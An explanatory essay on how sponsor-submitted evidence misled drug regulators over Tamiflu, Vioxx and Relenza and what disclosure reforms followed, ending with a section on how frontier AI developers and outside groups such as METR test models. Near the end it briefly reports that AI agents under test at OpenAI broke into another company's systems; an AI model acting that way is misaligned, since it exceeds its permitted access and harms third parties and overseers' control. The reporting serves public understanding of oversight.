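Britain spent £424 million on Tamiflu and wrote off £74 million of it, about 17%, because storage problems had made some of the stock unusable. This loss was unrelated to whether the drug worked. Trust the Evidence's *The Government’s Answer to the Inevitable Winter Crisis* also gives the £74 million figure.

A government can reasonably buy a drug on incomplete evidence before a pandemic, since it can't run the trial it wants until the pandemic arrives. Dobson's analysis offers some support for the British assumption of 40 to 50% fewer complications in patients who have confirmed flu and start treatment early. No randomised trial supported the assumption that deaths would fall by the same amount.

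In the United States, Jefferson sued Roche under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. He alleged that Roche had misled the government into buying $1.4 billion of Tamiflu for its stockpile, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCA Suit Alleging Manufacturer Fraudulently Induced HHS to Stockpile $1.4B of Tamiflu* (2020). That figure comes from the lawsuit and is not an audited total. The case dates from 2014, the year of the review, so from then on Jefferson stood to gain financially if a court found that Roche had exaggerated the drug's benefits. His financial interest deserves the same weight as Roche's funding of Dobson and Muthuri.

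In September 2020 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims, if true, would amount to a violation. Jefferson moved to drop the suit in July 2023 and Roche agreed, as Bloomberg Law's *Hoffmann-La Roche Whistleblower Drops Tamiflu Fraud Suit* (2023) reported. The case ended without a verdict on whether Roche had misled anyone.

### What disclosure could and couldn't settle

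The full reports did not overturn the claim that Tamiflu shortens flu. They made its side effects easier to measure and showed how little evidence supported the diagnoses recorded as "pneumonia". Using the reports, critics and Roche-funded researchers got nearly the same numbers when they counted the same patients, an agreement no one could have established in 2009.

It is still unclear whether Tamiflu keeps outpatients out of hospital, because even 15 trials had too few hospital admissions between them to settle the question. Roche's treatment trials mostly enrolled people well enough to stay at home, so even the full reports could not show whether the drug saves critically ill patients. Results from the first sizeable trial to test this came out 27 years after the FDA approved the drug.

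## How can evidence submitted by a sponsor mislead a regulator?

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) both knew of the trials behind Tamiflu, yet the labels they approved differed on whether it prevents complications. That can happen without anyone lying. A sponsor may never submit some of its evidence, or may submit it in a form that hides a risk. A regulator may also fail to request evidence it is entitled to see, or receive all the evidence and not act on it.

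The Vioxx case includes something close to each of these. Merck withheld its April 2001 analysis of deaths in its Alzheimer's trials, and the FDA did not receive a count done that way until 2003. Its July 2001 safety report made the excess of deaths look smaller by applying different counting rules to two trials. Merck says it told the FDA at the time that data on patients who had stopped treatment would come later, and the agency could have insisted on seeing those deaths at once. The FDA also had the VIGOR results for 21 months before the label described the heart attacks. Merck did give the FDA the three heart attacks missing from the VIGOR article, so their omission misled doctors rather than the regulator.

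### The reports nobody had assessed

The clearest case of evidence that never reached a regulator involved Roche, though it had little to do with Tamiflu. During a routine British inspection in 2012, Roche identified about 80,000 reports on American patients that it had not evaluated as possible side effects. In June, the European Medicines Agency (2012) announced that these included 15,161 reports of deaths. The inspectors also found faults in how Roche had evaluated and passed on about 23,000 suspected side effects from its ordinary reporting systems and 600 from clinical trials.

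The 80,000 reports came from a programme that helped patients with insurance and payment. It dated back to 1997, according to Fox News' *European Union clears Roche drugs after probe into lax safety reports*. The number of deaths is less alarming than it looks because the programme recorded every death, whatever the cause, to manage insurance claims and shipments. Roche was the world's biggest maker of cancer drugs, so many of these patients would have died of their disease. Tamiflu was one of the 19 medicines under investigation, but such a programme probably dealt mainly with long, expensive treatments rather than five-day courses of flu capsules.

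The EMA reviewed the additional data and in November 2013 reported no important new safety concerns about any of the drugs. The infringement procedure it had opened in October 2012 took longer. This was the first under a regulation that allowed fines of up to 5% of a company's annual EU turnover, according to CHEManager's *Roche May Face Fines for Lax Drug-Safety Reporting*. The discovery of a further 1.2 million records at Genentech, Roche's American subsidiary, then led to new inspections. Roche challenged how the British regulator was conducting them and lost in the High Court in 2015, according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*.

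The EMA sent its first findings to the European Commission in April 2014. The Commission asked for more work in July 2015 and received the final report a year later. It closed the case without a penalty on 15 December 2017, according to the European Commission's *Pharma investigations* (2017). The European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche* reports that Roche had accepted all the inspection findings and that the Commission was satisfied with the company's corrections.

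Nothing in this record suggests that Roche knew of a danger and concealed it. But Roche had not evaluated the reports, so regulators would have missed any danger in them even without concealment. Leniency is understandable when the reviews find no harm to patients, but the inquiry was confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether the five-year investigation should have ended in a fine.

Roche also seems to have lost track of at least one trial. *Ensuring safe and effective drugs* (Jefferson, Doshi and colleagues, 2011) describes a large Tamiflu trial by Roche's Shanghai office that was missing from the head office's list of 101 trials, although an English report on it had existed since July 2001.

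### Two labels for Tamiflu

The American label said that serious bacterial infections can follow flu and that Tamiflu "has not been shown to prevent such complications". Gilead (2000), the American company that invented the drug and licensed it to Roche, repeated the sentence in a press release that December. But *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* notes that the European label claimed Tamiflu reduced complications significantly, with a p-value of 0.001.

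These statements contradict each other a little less than critics suggest. The American statement is about serious bacterial infections. The complications in Roche's pooled trials were mainly bronchitis and pneumonia that a doctor had diagnosed and treated with antibiotics. A drug could reduce how many people get antibiotics for a cough without having been shown to prevent serious infections. A health minister deciding on a stockpile would probably have missed this distinction.

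The labels also gave different impressions of how well Tamiflu protected the patients most at risk from flu. In safety information for American health professionals, Roche (2006) wrote that people with chronic heart or lung disease had complications as often on Tamiflu as on placebo. The Kaiser article had reported fewer complications in high-risk patients who took the drug. The two groups may not match exactly, but a doctor treating a patient with emphysema would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two documents about whether Tamiflu reduced the risk of complications.

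The FDA received more material than the EMA. Roche's American application ran to at least 363 volumes, and the FDA examined the trials in perhaps more detail than anyone outside Roche, according to a BMJ press release in Medical Xpress' *Effects of Tamiflu still uncertain, warn experts, as Roche continues to withhold* (2012). The EMA had partial reports and admitted that it had not asked Roche for the rest, although the law entitled it to do so. Cohen recorded that Roche told the BMJ it had shared the reports on all ten Kaiser trials with both agencies. The EMA's and Roche's accounts can both be true if Roche sent the EMA the main section of each report without the protocols and other attachments.

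When the FDA considered Tamiflu for approval, it chose not to review M76001, the largest treatment trial. Roche never published that trial in a journal, but it was one of the ten in the Kaiser analysis. The FDA's caution about complications may therefore reflect less evidence as well as a stricter reading of it.

The FDA's stricter reading probably mattered more. Roche remarked that the FDA, unlike other agencies, would not accept a doctor's diagnosis of pneumonia, bronchitis or sinusitis as proof. Roche's trials had no chest X-rays, so even with every missing page, the EMA would have lacked X-ray proof of pneumonia. The protocols would at least have shown its assessors that the trials had no common definition of pneumonia.

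According to Gilead (2000), Roche withdrew its first European application for Tamiflu in May 2000 after members of the assessment committee raised questions, and promised to resubmit it as soon as possible. Approval took two more years.

### How two agencies read the Relenza trials

The disagreement over Relenza, the rival flu drug, is better documented. *Why European and United States drug regulators are not speaking with one voice* (Mulinari and Davis, 2017) compares the FDA's files with those of the Swedish Medical Products Agency, which assessed Relenza on behalf of other European countries. The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, gave both agencies the same three main trials.

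| Trial | Patients | Days of illness saved, everyone randomised (95% confidence interval) | Days saved, confirmed flu (95% confidence interval) | Complications in confirmed flu, Relenza and placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Hemisphere | 455 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.25) | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) | 24% and 30% |
| Europe | 356 | 2.5 (0.75 to 3.5) | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) | 24% and 33% |
| North America | 777 | 0.5 (-0.5 to 1.0) | 1.0 (0 to 1.5) | 15% and 22% |

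The North American trial had nearly half the patients and the weakest result. Glaxo Wellcome told both agencies that the trial was not negative, only less positive than the others, and sent each a list of its secondary results that favoured Relenza. The company also proposed pooling the three trials, which gave a statistically significant benefit of 1.5 days for people with confirmed flu. The pooled figure hid the North American trial's weak result.

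Michael Elashoff, a statistician at the FDA, reanalysed the data and found that the trials differed by more than chance would explain. He also found that patients in the North American trial had used almost twice as much relief medicine, such as paracetamol, as those in the European one. A new drug has less to add when patients are already treating their symptoms. Barbara Styrt, the medical reviewer, gave little weight to the favourable results on secondary outcomes because the company had tested so many of them. The FDA refused to pool the trials, and the American label described their results separately.

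In Sweden a single clinical assessor, Ingrid Uhnoo, did the main review. She too considered the North American trial essentially negative, and her agency sent the company 42 questions, two of them about that trial. The company answered much as it had answered the FDA. The Swedish agency recorded the point as resolved, "although no new data to explain the difference" had arrived. The agency did not normally reanalyse companies' data, so Uhnoo had little evidence with which to challenge the company's explanation. In 2001 the pooled result went into the European label.

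The first Swedish label for Relenza, from March 1999, also claimed a stronger effect in some patients with chronic heart and lung disease. The three trials included 28 heart patients, and in two of the trials those on Relenza took longer to recover than those on placebo. The first Europe-wide label, released that June, omitted the claim, probably because other European regulators objected.

Mulinari and Davis side with the FDA on nearly everything, and they are right about the length of illness. But the case for pooling the trials was stronger for complications. The three trials gave similar differences of six, nine and seven percentage points, and pooling is meant for such results. Styrt raised a better objection to pooling after reading the forms that doctors had filled in for each patient. The doctors had recorded complications differently from trial to trial, and the total included sore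 throats as well as pneumonia.

This evidence concerns one drug, and the Swedish assessor declined to be interviewed. Tamiflu went through the EMA's central procedure, not a national one, so the Swedish files can only suggest why its labels diverged. But they are consistent with what is known about how the EMA handled Tamiflu, since its assessors also lacked the full reports.

### What the FDA did with its conclusions

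The FDA acted against Roche advertising that conflicted with its view of Tamiflu. In a letter of 14 April 2000, it objected to the claim that the drug "reduces the duration of the flu", which it thought overstated the benefit, according to Pink Sheet's *Roche Tamiflu Ad Letter Continues FDA Scrutiny Of New Flu Drugs*. It also objected to a radio commercial with a celebrity endorsement. Doshi and colleagues add that the FDA cited Roche for breaking the law by claiming that Tamiflu reduced complications.

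The FDA did not hold the rest of the government to the same standard. Its parent department, the US Department of Health and Human Services, stockpiled Tamiflu, expecting it to cut hospital admissions and save lives. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cited Roche's trials as evidence that the drug reduced complications. Doshi and colleagues found no sign that the FDA ever challenged either body. The government was therefore buying the drug for a benefit that its own regulator would not let Roche advertise. This is partly because the FDA licenses drugs and does not write flu policy. But its reviewers had studied the trials closely and could easily have explained in public why they doubted the claim.

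In 2000 the Swedish agency's marketing unit complained about the advertised claim that Relenza shortened flu by one to 2.5 days. Few patients with flu-like symptoms have flu, so most would benefit less than that. Glaxo Wellcome won the case by pointing out that the agency had approved the same figures for the label.

### What regulators saw and what journals printed

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues checked how many of the trials that companies had sent the FDA were also published in journals. They searched for an article on each of the 74 trials, with 12,564 patients in total, in the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants.

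| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journal articles reported that 48 of 51 trials (94%) had succeeded, while the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so publication inflated it by about a third.

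When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, all 12 drugs still beat placebo, so the missing trials had exaggerated the drugs' benefits but had not made ineffective drugs look effective. The team could not tell whether companies had failed to write up the trials with unfavorable results or journals had rejected them. Rejection would not easily explain the 11 trials that were published as successes. The FDA judged each trial by the main outcome in its protocol, whereas a journal's readers usually had only the article.

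The study is reassuring about regulators in one respect, because the FDA had received the failed trials and recognised that they had failed. But the study took its list of trials from the FDA's files, so it could not detect a trial that a company had never submitted.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were more likely to report that the product worked, with a relative risk of 1.27 (1.19 to 1.37), and more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, at 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did. The estimate for harms, 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93), was too imprecise to be useful.

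The sponsored studies scored about as well as the others on standard checks of quality, and better on blinding, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. Companies may choose a weak comparison drug or leave failed trials unpublished. The difference may also have an innocent cause, since a company paying for a large trial will usually pick a drug that has already done well in smaller ones. The review can't separate these explanations, and it compares studies with one another, not with what regulators received. Its findings suggest that an inspector who checks only whether a trial was properly run will miss much of a sponsor's influence, because sponsors make the most important choices before the trial starts or after it ends.

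### What reviewers needed to catch a problem

FDA reviewers found serious problems with both drugs in data that the sponsors had supplied. They confirmed the heart attacks in VIGOR from Merck's submission, and they refused a claim about Tamiflu that much of the world accepted. A regulator can depend on a company for evidence without automatically accepting the company's conclusions.

A regulator needs the underlying records to detect problems in a sponsor's evidence. Elashoff had the patients' data, so he could test whether the Relenza trials really differed. Styrt could see that doctors had recorded complications inconsistently because she had their forms. A summary table would not have revealed either problem. The FDA also gave the work to a team that had medical and statistical reviewers and enough time to disagree with the company. The Swedish agency had a statistician on the board that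 checked its assessments, but a statistician did not normally work on the primary review.

A regulator has the most power to demand answers while a company is waiting for approval. Sweden's regulator used that power 42 times, but it didn't help much with the North American trial, because the agency couldn't check the answers and had to decide whether to believe them.

The known cases make the system look somewhat better than it is, because they exclude any risk that a company hid successfully. Even in the Alzheimer's trials, the reviewers noticed a problem without seeing Merck's strongest analysis. A reviewer who finds a problem may still be overruled. The FDA's outside advisers voted 13 to 4 against recommending Relenza, but the agency approved it, partly because it wanted a new flu drug in case the virus became resistant to the old ones. Elashoff also warned that more than 70% of the trial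 patients had flu, while probably fewer than 20% of the people taking the drug in practice would. If Relenza shortened illness by 1.5 days for those with flu and did nothing for the rest, the average benefit at 20% would be about seven hours. His medical colleagues preferred to judge the drug on patients with confirmed flu.

After approval the FDA lost most of its leverage over Merck, and the agency's doubts about the flu drugs stayed in reviews that few doctors read. Mulinari and Davis found that researchers on both sides of the Tamiflu dispute cited the FDA in support but neither mentioned the agency's refusal to pool the Relenza trials, and the agency did not correct them.

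Outsiders sometimes had to publish evidence of harm before a regulator confirmed it. GlaxoSmithKline had been selling Avandia, a diabetes drug, for five years when a 2004 legal settlement required the company to post the results of all its trials. Steven Nissen, one of the cardiologists who had questioned Vioxx in 2001, then pooled 42 trials, 35 of them unpublished, and found more heart attacks among patients taking Avandia. The FDA later confirmed the result with data on individual patients, as Jefferson and colleagues pointed out in 2011.

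## What changed in drug regulation afterwards, and has it worked?

Merck and the FDA took 14 months to agree on a new Vioxx label, partly because the agency could not order one. In September 2007 Congress gave it that power in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which also required companies to post trial results on a public website. European and Canadian regulators later began publishing companies' study reports. These reforms have made trials much easier to find and check. But the FDA hardly enforces the requirement to post results, and none of the new rules would have revealed the internal Merck documents that came out in lawsuits.

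### Ordering a label change or a new trial

Under the 2007 Act, the FDA can tell a company that new safety information belongs on a drug's label. The company has 30 days to propose wording or explain why it disagrees. Talks normally last no more than another 30 days. The FDA then has 15 days to order the change, and the company has 15 more to comply. The whole process takes about three months, unless someone extends the talks or appeals. Fines start at up to $250,000 and can reach $10 million if the company keeps refusing. The maker of a drug as successful as Vioxx could afford that, but defying an order would also give a strong argument to anyone who later sued.

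The power is useful only when the FDA wants to act, and according to David Graham, its senior managers saw no need to act in the summer of 2004.

The Act also lets the FDA require a safety study of a drug already on sale, including a randomised trial if weaker evidence isn't enough. Merck's executives could no longer drop a heart trial because they saw no marketing need for it. But a large trial still takes years. In 2005, before it had the new power, the FDA let Pfizer keep selling Celebrex on condition that the company ran a heart safety trial. The trial, PRECISION, enrolled about 24,000 people with arthritis from 2006 and reported in 2016. It found Celebrex no worse for the heart than naproxen or ibuprofen. However, more than two thirds of the patients had stopped taking their pills by then, which tends to hide differences between drugs.

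To get faster warnings, Congress told the FDA to build a system by 2012 that could search the medical records of 100 million people. The resulting system, called Sentinel, leaves the records with insurers and hospitals. The FDA sends each of them the same program, such as one that counts heart attacks among people who have started a drug, and they send back the totals.

Sentinel could have collected enough data on Vioxx within weeks to detect a 50% increase in heart attacks. American pharmacies dispensed about 100 million Vioxx prescriptions in a little over five years. If each lasted a month, patients took the drug for about 1.5 million patient-years annually, and a system covering a third of Americans would have covered 500,000 of those. Detecting a 50% increase requires about 190 heart attacks. At the rate Psaty gave for naproxen users, that many would occur in roughly 13,000 patient-years,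 split between Vioxx and the comparison drug.

An early signal from Sentinel would still have faced Sandra Kweder's objection that people who take a new painkiller may already have worse hearts. Adding patients narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove that error. Regulators would still have needed a trial, and the signal would have been a good reason to order one.

### Registering trials and posting results

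In September 2004, the month Merck withdrew Vioxx, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling patients in or after July 2005. Any company that might want to publish a trial therefore had to disclose at the start that the trial existed and what main outcome it would measure.

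Registration would have helped readers of the Kaiser article on Tamiflu, who could have looked up the eight trials missing from the journals. It would have helped readers of the VIGOR article less, because a registry entry lists outcomes but doesn't normally give the date when analysts will stop counting each one. Readers could still have missed the two cut-off dates.

The editors had no power over a company that did not plan to publish. Section 801 of the 2007 Act therefore made registration a legal duty for many trials and also required results to be posted, as the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) explains. Results are normally due a year after the trial's completion. Since January 2017 a more detailed rule has required sponsors to post the number of deaths from any cause in each group.

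Under that requirement, Merck would have had to post the deaths in trial 091, one of its Alzheimer's trials, about two years before the journal article appeared. Merck could still have chosen how long to count deaths, but it would have had to state the period, and a careful reader might have noticed that it used a different one for trial 078, another of its Alzheimer's trials. Posting the results of 078 would have come too late to help the patients in it, because results are due only after a trial ends.

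Many trials are not covered by the law, including phase 1 trials, the small early studies that often test a drug in healthy volunteers. *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, from the independent monitoring website FDAAA TrialsTracker, criticizes the Act for covering only "a narrow subgroup of trials".

In April, the FDA (2026) announced that no results had been posted for 29.6% of the trials whose results were probably due by law. On 30 March, it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. Reporting is much better than in 2000, when nobody had to post results, but this is a poor record for a law that is nearly 20 years old.

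The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day. Its own list of violations shows no fines in the past five years, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the agency to do more. The FDA agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to commit to fines, according to the trade publisher Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. At the maximum rate, a sponsor would owe about $3.65 million for a trial one year overdue. That would alarm a university, but a company protecting a bestselling drug might simply pay it.

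The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". He may be right, but the 29.6% figure can't establish that, because we don't know what the missing results were and some of the 3,000 trials had public funding. A professor who has moved to another university and forgotten an old trial leaves the same blank entry as a company hiding a failure. Fining a few large companies would soon show how many results are missing because someone forgot to report them.

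### Publishing the study reports

The Cochrane reviewers needed protocols and full reports, not just the totals in a registry entry. The EMA's 2010 policy helped them by letting anyone request a report. Its next policy committed the agency to publishing the reports behind a drug application without waiting for a request. The policy covers applications submitted after 1 January 2015, according to Citeline's *Wait over for landmark EMA policy on trial data access*, so anyone who wants reports on an older drug such as Tamiflu still has to request them. The EMA launched its public website in October 2016 with more than 100 reports, according to Citeline's *It’s Started*.

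The EMA stopped publishing clinical data at the end of 2018, when it was moving from London to the Netherlands because of Brexit, and then the pandemic began. It published data on covid medicines but did not resume for others until 2023. The gap of nearly five years was long, even given the move and the pandemic. EMA's *Clinical data publication* explains that the restart covered medicines with new active substances that the agency's committee assessed from September 2023 onwards.

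The European Medicines Agency published 5,370 clinical documents from 92 procedures in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to its *Key Figures in 2025*. The documents include summaries as well as trial reports, so the number of trials is smaller. They don't include databases of individual patients' data like those Dobson and colleagues used for Tamiflu.

It is harder to establish how often outsiders use the reports. The EMA says that use of the website rose in 2024 and levelled off in 2025, but gives no numbers. It received 732 requests for unpublished documents in 2025, most of them from drug companies, with academics second. These requests cover every kind of document the agency holds. In 2020 the most requested documents were companies' plans for managing their drugs' risks, according to Citeline's *EMA Cites EU Data Protection Rules, HQ Relocation For 2020 Transparency Dip*.

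Few researchers have the time or money to work through more than 160,000 pages on two flu drugs, as the Cochrane team did, so light use by academics would not be surprising. Publishing a report may still do some good even if nobody downloads it, because a company that expects critics to read it has a reason to describe its counting rules clearly.

The EU Clinical Trials Regulation, in force since January 2022, covers trials that the EMA's policy misses because they never become part of a drug application. Sponsors must register drug trials on one public system and post a summary of the results within a year of the trial's end, with a version for lay readers. After the regulator's decision on a new drug, the company must also post the study reports behind the application. The regulation has covered all ongoing trials only since the end of January 2025, so it is too early to judge compliance.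 The most visible addition so far, a searchable map of ongoing trials described in EMA's *Key Achievements in 2025*, will mainly help patients who want to join a trial.

Canada's policy on study reports is broader and includes medical devices, as well as products that the regulator rejected or the company withdrew. It rests on Vanessa's Law, named after a 15-year-old girl who died in 2000 after taking a stomach drug. Health Canada, the national regulator, must release a company's clinical information within 120 days of finishing its review, according to Clinical Trials Arena. By the third year of a four-year phase-in, it had released data from more than 160 submissions, according to *Optimizing the Data Available Via Health Canada's Clinical Information Portal*. For decisions made before 20 March 2019, people have to request the data, and some requests wait while staff digitise paper files,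 according to Health Canada's *Clinical information releases in progress*.

Canada has been slower on registration. In July 2026 it asked sponsors to register trials and disclose results, but its guidance is not legally binding (Fasken, *Health Canada Launches Clinical Trial Search Portal and Registration and Results Disclosure*, 2026). The recommended deadline for summary results is 12 months after the last patient's main measurements, according to Emergo by UL, a consultancy.

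The FDA publishes its own reviewers' assessments of the drugs it approves, but not the companies' study reports. It began a pilot scheme to publish those reports in 2018, released them for one prostate cancer drug, and ended the scheme two years later. An American researcher who wants the full report on an American company's trial may therefore do best to request it from European or Canadian regulators.

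### Privacy, trade secrets and the courts

Suppose a report describes an 83-year-old woman, treated at a clinic in a small town, who died of a stroke on 4 March. A neighbour could recognise her even with her name deleted, so companies also replace the age with a range and remove the date and the clinic. The EMA and Health Canada both suggest keeping the chance of identifying a patient below 0.09, which roughly means each patient should look the same as ten others.

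The details that could identify a patient are often the ones a safety reviewer needs. A reader of a heavily edited report on Merck's ADVANTAGE trial could count the disputed death of the 73-year-old woman, but probably couldn't tell whether she had had a heart attack. Privacy is a good reason to edit such accounts, but not to withhold tables of deaths.

Drug companies also argue that the reports are commercially valuable. They pay for the trials, and a competitor could use the reports to plan its own research, or to win approval in a country that lets it rely on another company's data. The EMA's figures give this some support, since companies make most of the requests, presumably for commercial reasons.

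The American company PTC Therapeutics went to the EU's highest court to challenge the EMA's decision to release a report on its muscular dystrophy drug, and lost in January 2020. The court refused to presume that study reports are confidential, so a company must identify the sensitive passages and explain how releasing them would harm it. Citeline's *Big Win For EMA On Transparency* reports that the industry was disappointed but said it supported responsible data sharing. Companies must also justify any commercial redactions in the reports the EMA publishes, according to Citeline's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies Ahead Of Relaunching Clinical Data Transparency*.

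This answer to the industry seems right. A manufacturing method or an unannounced plan for another drug can be a real secret, and a company can ask to black it out. The number of heart attacks in each trial group should not be treated the same way, because doctors and patients need it to decide whether to use the drug. European and American laws also bar rivals for some years from relying on a company's data to get copies of its drug approved, so publication harms the company less than it might appear.

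In Canada, the dispute reached court after Peter Doshi, one of the Cochrane reviewers, asked Health Canada for trial data on Tamiflu, Relenza and three vaccines. The regulator would release the data only if he signed a confidentiality agreement, much as Roche had demanded in 2009. In July 2018 the Federal Court ruled that Health Canada's condition was unreasonable.

### What the lawsuits uncovered

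Disclosure rules cover trials and applications, not what employees write to each other, so no registry would have contained the April 2001 memorandum on deaths in Merck's Alzheimer's trials. Most of Merck's internal papers became public through discovery, the process that lets Americans who sue a company demand its documents and question its staff under oath before the trial.

By October 2007 Merck faced about 26,600 lawsuits. It had won 12 jury verdicts and lost five, partly because a plaintiff had to show that Vioxx had caused a particular heart attack. At the relative risk of 2.25 found in the APPROVe trial, about 56% of the heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx were beyond the number expected without it (1.25 divided by 2.25). At a relative risk of 1.5, only a third would be. Nobody could tell which patients had the extra heart attacks and strokes, and even the plaintiffs'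 chief negotiator called this kind of proof "a very difficult issue".

Merck (2007) announced in November that it would pay a fixed $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims, $4 billion for heart attacks and $850 million for strokes. A claimant needed medical proof of the injury, a record of at least 30 pills, and evidence of taking Vioxx within 14 days before the injury. Merck had used the same 14-day limit when it counted deaths in trial 078. The limit was a practical way to divide a fixed sum, but someone who had a heart attack a month after their last pill got nothing.

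| Resolution | Amount | What Merck admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Injury settlement, 2007 | $4.85 billion | Neither causation nor fault |
| Criminal plea, 2011 | $321,636,000 | Promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA approved that use |
| Civil settlement with federal and state governments, 2011 | $628,364,000 | Nothing beyond the criminal plea |

The criminal case over Vioxx was only indirectly about the drug's heart risks. In the agreement printed in *United States v. Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2011), Merck admitted one misdemeanour, selling a misbranded drug between May 1999 and April 2002. The drug was misbranded because sales staff had promoted it for rheumatoid arthritis, and the label gave no directions for that use. Merck pleaded guilty in court on 16 December 2011 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Merck Sharp & Dohme Pleads Guilty to Misbranding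 Vioxx*, 2011), and the judge approved the fine the following April (Gaffney, *Merck Settles Vioxx Criminal Charges With US for $322 Million*, 2012).

The agreement put Merck's gain from the offence at $536,060,000. After a reduction for Merck's cooperation, sentencing guidelines suggested a fine of 0.6 to 1.2 times that amount, and the government accepted the minimum. The fine alone left Merck with 40% of the gain. The civil payment brought the total to $950 million, but that payment also settled separate claims.

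Those claims included the government's allegation that from April 2000 Merck's representatives had made misleading statements about the drug's cardiovascular safety. The government also alleged that the company had misled the state agencies that decide which drugs Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, will cover. Merck "expressly denies" these allegations in the settlement. The federal government received $426 million and the states $202 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*.

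Prosecutors also agreed not to bring further charges against the company over its reporting to the FDA, though they kept the right to prosecute individuals. No criminal court considered whether Merck's July 2001 report to the agency broke the law, which is the question that matters most for the Alzheimer's trials. Merck (2011) maintained that it had acted "responsibly and in good faith" and pointed out that the government had found no basis for blaming senior management, but the plea agreement limits that finding to the offence Merck admitted.

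Some lawsuits changed how Merck worked. In 2010 it settled, again without admitting wrongdoing, with shareholders who had sued in the company's name. It agreed to appoint a chief medical officer and register its clinical trials. A Merck spokesman said many of the changes were complete or under way, according to Claims Journal's *Drugmaker Merck Settles Shareholder Lawsuits Related to Vioxx* (2010).

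Litigation is a slow and haphazard way to learn about a drug. The April 2001 memorandum reached medical journals seven years after Merck's statistician wrote it. Lawyers look for documents that help their clients, so the public record may leave out documents that would make Merck look better. After a settlement, lawyers also have little reason to keep looking.

It has also skewed the comparison between the two companies. Merck may look worse than Roche partly because many more people have read its internal memos. Tens of thousands of people claimed that Vioxx had injured them, which made Merck's files worth searching. Someone who took Tamiflu for five days and got no benefit had little to sue over. Tom Jefferson's case against Roche ended in 2023 without a verdict, and no comparable collection of Roche's internal papers has become public.

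## Who tests frontier AI systems, and who reports the results?

Unlike a drug company, an AI developer generally doesn't need a regulator's approval to release a new product. The companies that make the most capable models, known as frontier models, have written their own safety policies and use their own tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Outsiders now check parts of this work, mostly on terms the developer has agreed to. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and outside investigators were able to check some of OpenAI's account against the agents' own records.

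### How a developer assesses its own model

The developer's safety policy defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Before a release, the company's staff test whether the new model could, for example, take over the work of AI researchers or help someone make a biological weapon. The company then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and publishes a system card describing the tests and results. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in 2026, is 244 pages long.

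The developer can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment published in August, lists new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel chemical and biological weapons. The weapons threshold used to be whether a model could significantly help people trying to make such weapons, and is now whether it can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new threshold strictly harder to cross, and complained that Anthropic's policy described the change as a revision while the system card described it as a clarification.

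"Significantly help" is vague, so there is a case for naming the ability that matters most. But a model could remove several smaller obstacles to making a weapon without replacing a leading virologist, and the new wording would not cover that. Anthropic published the change, so readers can judge it, but nobody outside the company had to approve it.

### Who checked the conclusions on Claude Opus 5.5?

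Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names two outside organisations that tested the model before release: Frontier Design, and METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. The table lists four conclusions from the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and the outside checks on them.

| Anthropic's conclusion | Outside check |
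|---|---|
| The model has abilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones | None cited in the summary |
| AI has not produced a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development | METR tested the model's abilities, but not whether it met the threshold |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | METR reviewed the written argument and published its review four weeks after the release |
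| There is no sign that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities | None cited in the summary |

Frontier Design may have looked at some of the other areas, so an empty cell doesn't prove that no outsider tested them.

METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, one of them a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. In its summary, METR (2026) says it was trying to judge whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic, or would do so now. It did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policy, or to assess alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended. METR was not paid, and it approved the final text, but Anthropic could edit the draft.

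Anthropic wrote in the card that external testing was "consistent with" its conclusion about the pace of development. That is accurate, but weaker than it may sound. A sustained doubling would mean Anthropic makes a year's progress in six months. Five tasks can show a model is too weak to replace researchers, which is useful evidence against a doubling. METR would have needed Anthropic's internal records to measure the company's actual pace.

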